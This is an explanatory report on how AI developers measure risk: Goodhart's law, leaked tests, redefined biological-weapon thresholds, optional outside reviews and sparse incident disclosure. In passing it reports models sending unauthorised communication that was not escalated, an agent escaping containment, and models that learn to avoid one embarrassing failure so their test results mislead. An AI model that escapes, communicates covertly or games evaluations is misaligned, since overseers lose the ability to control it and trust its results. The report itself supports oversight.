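When pay or reputation depends on a measure, people tend to improve the measure without improving what it stands for, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In AI this can happen by accident if test questions get into a model's training data and it learns the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argued that such problems posed little significant risk. Anthropic's August risk report included a review by one of its own models, which noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. The company's clearest capability tests had also stopped showing improvements because the models scored too close to the maximum.

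Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret and building others after training. The revised system card for GPT-6 Astra identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training. The test based on the Hugging Face incident needs particular care, because a developer has a strong incentive to train its next model not to repeat a recent embarrassing incident. A good result may mean only that the model has learned to avoid that particular mistake.

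Schwarzer and Niekum train models to make an indicator more accurate. They adjust a model until forecasts from a small set of prompts match its worst results on a larger set, and they discourage changes that would make it riskier. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of forecasts for new cases by factors of 14 to 60. The idea is promising, but a developer who used it would need to check the forecast on new prompts, preferably of kinds not used in training.

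### Companies that choose their own indicators

Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to models that could "significantly help" someone make them. According to The Next Web, it now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may provide significant help to relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. It looks bad when a company changes a threshold that its own models may already have met, though there can be good reasons to replace a vague criterion.

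The oil industry also leaves indicators of this kind to each company, and AI companies could reasonably ask for the same freedom, provided outsiders can check the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

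Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of the risk reports. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested one by the time of the August report. An optional review is a much weaker safeguard than a compulsory one, because the reports that most need checking may not be reviewed.

Outsiders also struggle to calculate their own indicators, because companies publish so little about individual incidents. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July 2026, and wrote in a follow-up letter that the company had not answered. He also noted in the letter that OpenAI had admitted that one of its teams saw unauthorised communication by its models in late May but did not escalate it. An incident's score could change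 a great deal depending on whether it was discovered at once or after two months.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how an agent escaped might help others repeat it. Anthropic removed one incident from its August report. The review by its own model called that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. Such a version could say when the incident began, when somebody noticed it, which barriers failed and which one stopped it. Outsiders could then compare it with other agent incidents without learning how to repeat it.
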